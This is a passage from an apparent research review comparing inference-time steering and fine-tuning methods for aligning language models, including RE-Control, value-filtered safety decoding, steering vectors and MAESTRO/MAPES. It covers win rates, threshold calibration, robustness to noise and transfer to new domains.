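Pref-CTRL did better in all six rows, but the rows cover only three sets of responses, each scored by two judges. If the two methods were equally good and the judges always agreed on the winner, Pref-CTRL would still lead on all three sets one time in eight. The results make it more likely than not that Pref-CTRL has a small advantage, but they don't establish it.

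### Low win rates on Nectar

Most win rates on PKU-SafeRLHF are more than double those on Nectar. The lower rates don't mean that steering failed on Nectar, because the preferred response used for comparison there is presumably the highest-ranked of several, whereas in PKU-SafeRLHF it is the better of two.

Suppose a model's responses are as good, on average, as those in the dataset. If a prompt has K responses in the dataset, the model's response is equally likely to rank anywhere among the K + 1, so it beats the best of the K with probability 1/(K + 1). That is 33% when K is 2 and 20% when K is 4. A win rate of 31% against the best of four would therefore be a better result than 33% against the better of two. The responses in Nectar may also come from stronger models.

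Ties could lower the figures further, since a judge may often give two good answers the same score. For these reasons, we can compare the two methods' win rates within one dataset but not between Nectar and PKU-SafeRLHF.

### RE-Control on harmful questions

In an earlier transfer test, Kong and colleagues trained the value function on HH-RLHF and then steered Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, another chat model, on HarmfulQA, a dataset of harmful questions for testing whether a model will answer them. HarmfulQA has no reference responses, so they used GPT-4 to compare each steered response with that of the unsteered base model.

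All the methods in the test also used the same instruction to be helpful and harmless. RE-Control had the highest win rate on both language models, though the researchers give the values only in a chart. Because the methods shared the instruction, the ranking is good evidence that RE-Control's edits transferred better than the alternatives. But its win rate over the base model combines the effects of the edits and the instruction.

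The researchers didn't report rewards for the HarmfulQA test because they expected the reward model to be inaccurate on unfamiliar data. The value function learned from that reward model's scores, so it should have the same weakness. Steering may have worked anyway because the value function's gradient still pointed in roughly the right direction. HarmfulQA is also fairly close to the training data, since HH-RLHF contains many harmful requests. A harder test would use a value function trained only on ordinary advice.

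### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

RE-Control edits the state at every token, even when the unsteered answer would have been fine. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, propose intervening only when an answer seems likely to become unsafe. Their value function reads hidden states and predicts the probability that the response will be safe if the unsteered model finishes it. The steering rule is

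π(token | s) ∝ π_ref(token | s) if V(s + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where s is the prefix and c is a threshold. In practice, the language model proposes a token and the software accepts it if the value is high enough. Otherwise the model proposes up to 39 more. If none of them passes, the software takes the one with the highest value.

If the values are exact, we can limit how often the filter disturbs a safe answer. Suppose the unsteered model would answer a prompt safely 900 times out of 1,000. With c = 0.5, the filter disturbs a response only if it reaches a prefix from which an unsafe ending is more likely than a safe one. Among the responses that reach such a prefix, we therefore expect fewer safe endings than unsafe ones. There are only 100 unsafe responses, so the filter disturbs at most 100 of the 900 safe ones, or 11%. With c = 0.2, unsafe endings outnumber safe ones by at least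 four to one, and the limit falls to 25 out of 900, or 2.8%. For a prompt that the model answers safely with probability p, the general limit is

share of safe responses disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

A learned value function isn't exact, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold using a separate set of safe responses. For each response, they record the lowest value at any token, which shows whether a given threshold would have triggered an intervention. With 860 safe responses and a target of 5%, they pick the highest threshold that triggers interventions on no more than 42 of them. This keeps the expected rate of unnecessary interventions at or below 5% however bad the value function is, but a bad one requires a lower threshold and prevents fewer unsafe answers.

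The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration prompts. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and in a new domain the value function scores every answer about prescription drugs 0.2 too low. The filter would then also disturb safe answers whose lowest value should have been between 0.3 and 0.5. If the scores were 0.2 too high, it would let through more of the dangerous answers. RE-Control's edits would stay the same, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the value function's slope.

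Errors of this kind are a realistic worry because the value function's predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, even on familiar data. It still ranked responses well, giving a safe response a higher value than an unsafe one about 94% to 96% of the time. Developers could restore the limit on unnecessary interventions without retraining by choosing a new threshold with safe responses from the new domain, but this would not guarantee that the filter still catches unsafe answers.

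### How well does filtering cope with errors?

Einbinder and colleagues trained and calibrated separate value functions for HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, another safety dataset, so their main results don't involve a change of domain. They did test the effect of wrong values by adding random noise to them at every token. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model rated harmless. In the noisy columns, the noise's standard deviation was twice that of the values within a response.

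| Dataset | No steering | Filtering | Filtering with noise | Reweighting | Reweighting with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

Even with this much noise, filtering was safer than no steering, and it beat reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons across noise levels. Most of these figures have a standard error of about two points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

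Reweighting multiplies each token's probability by exp(V/η), and the researchers used η = 5, a very weak setting. Since V lies between 0 and 1, reweighting can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, which leaves little room for noise in V to hurt the results or for accurate values to improve them. The researchers chose the settings of the two methods to impose similar safety constraints, but stronger reweighting might have changed the comparison.

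When reweighting uses token values that are each off by at most e, the errors shift at most tanh(e/(2η)) of the total probability from some tokens to others. For e = 0.2, this limit is 2% at η = 5, 20% at η = 0.5 and 76% at η = 0.1. With filtering, errors of up to 0.2 can change whether a token is kept only if its true value is within 0.2 of the threshold. Filtering is therefore safer when few tokens have values close to the threshold.

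Errors in a new domain are probably systematic rather than random. Random noise changes at every token, so it may block a token once and let a similar one through later. A value function that wrongly scores all medical language as dangerous would repeat that error throughout a medical answer. In the paper's simulations, errors that pushed values towards the threshold reduced filtering's advantage over reweighting more than random errors of the same size did.

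Filtering also has drawbacks on familiar data. When the researchers let it change at most 5% of safe answers on HH-RLHF, 83% of responses were harmless, and there was no measurable safety benefit. The large gain in the table required raising that limit to 45%, which left only 44% of all responses unchanged. Changing a safe answer can also make it unsafe. When a user asked about Molotov cocktails, the unsteered model moved on to the history of the name, while the filtered model began to describe what they contain.

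### Fixed steering vectors on new tasks

A steering vector has no value function to adapt the edit to the current state, so it depends even more on one direction meaning the same thing in different tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested this with 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or rhyme.

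Each vector is the difference between a language model's average hidden states when it answers short general questions in the preferred style and when it answers them without that style. The strength and layer of the edit were tuned on questions of the same kind, and the vectors were then used for summaries and emails.

Even within the training domain, some preferences were hard to produce. Steering worked well for formal tone, bullet points and step-by-step structure in both language models, but badly for rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences. The successful preferences are close to how these models already write, or affect the whole text evenly. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so pushing every token in the same direction is a poor way to produce it.

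Many vectors became less effective on the new tasks, especially summaries. Vectors for addressing the reader as "you" and for using headers transferred badly in both models, while the vector for writing like a tweet became more effective. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because one judge scored the original answers from 0 to 100 and another scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. But that alone wouldn't easily explain why some preferences got stronger and others weaker.

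Combining vectors caused further losses. Using two at once lowered the average score for the preferred styles by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. The methods with the smallest drops often produced incoherent text. With four vectors on the new tasks, most methods produced text that expressed the preferences weakly or not at all.

One reason is that the method that kept the text most coherent scales every vector to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by a fixed strength. If four vectors are at right angles to one another, each preference gets a quarter of the push it would get alone, and the whole edit is half as long. This fits the researchers' finding that the text became more coherent as they added vectors, while the preferences faded. A stronger edit might restore the preferences, but developers would have to retune the strength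 for each number of preferences.

These results concern style more than helpfulness or safety, so we can't infer from them how RE-Control would do on the same tasks. RE-Control calculates a new edit at every token, which might help where a fixed vector fails. But its value function would first need to be trained on the particular preference, and there is no reason to expect one trained on general quality to score rhyming text higher.

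### New weights and new objectives in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models can also receive requests unlike those in their training. Some multi-objective methods put the user's weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train one model to follow them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) show in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that such a model may follow some weights badly if they were rare in its training.

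Models trained mostly on nearly equal objective weights, with one objective weighted above 90% in only about 0.2% of cases, still learned the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the Pareto front collapsed under the same training. Training on more extreme weights, with one objective above 90% in about 41% of cases, restored it. Whether a model works with unfamiliar weights therefore depends on the objectives, and developers can't easily know this in advance.

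MAESTRO changes the distribution of weights during training to favour those on which the current model earns the lowest reward. It reportedly achieves the best Pareto front on most tasks, with the largest gains where fixed distributions gave too little training. The method avoids unfamiliar weights rather than generalising to them. MO-ODPO and MOC also put the weights in the prompt, but don't adapt the training distribution in this way.

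Improving on an objective that the training ratings don't cover is a harder test than finding a new balance between objectives they do cover. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained models using UltraFeedback ratings of instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They gave each quality its own small set of parameters, trained each set with a version of DPO, and merged the results. They report that harmlessness also improved, although none of the ratings covered it.

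This is plausible if the qualities have a common basis. Before training, the directions in parameter space that improved each of the four qualities had an average cosine similarity of 0.51. If the slopes are equally steep, a small step chosen to improve one quality improves another by about half as much as an equally small step chosen to improve the second. But the similarity was measured only among the four trained qualities, and helpfulness often conflicts with harmlessness, so developers can't rely on the same benefit for every new objective.

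Gains on a familiar objective also varied when the dataset changed. On HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, MAPES raised accuracy by 9 and 10 points for two Llama models, but by only about half a point for two Qwen models. Ordinary DPO showed a similar pattern. The starting model can therefore matter as much as the alignment method, which is another reason to want results for Pref-CTRL's starting models without steering.

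### The models in these tests

RE-Control's transfer test used models with 7 billion parameters, and Pref-CTRL's experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion. Subbiah and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and say they can't tell whether the same limits apply to much larger models. Einbinder and colleagues used similarly sized models from Mistral and Meta, and a small Gemma 4 model. Kim and Lee used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

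Value functions and reward models that read text have steered models with 65 to 70 billion parameters, which shows transfer between models but doesn't test transfer between domains. A larger model might represent qualities such as caution more consistently, which would help a learned slope remain useful in a new domain. It might also answer well without steering, so steering could improve its answers less and a wrong edit could harm them more. A useful experiment would train one value function for a larger model, then compare the model with and without steering in several new domains.
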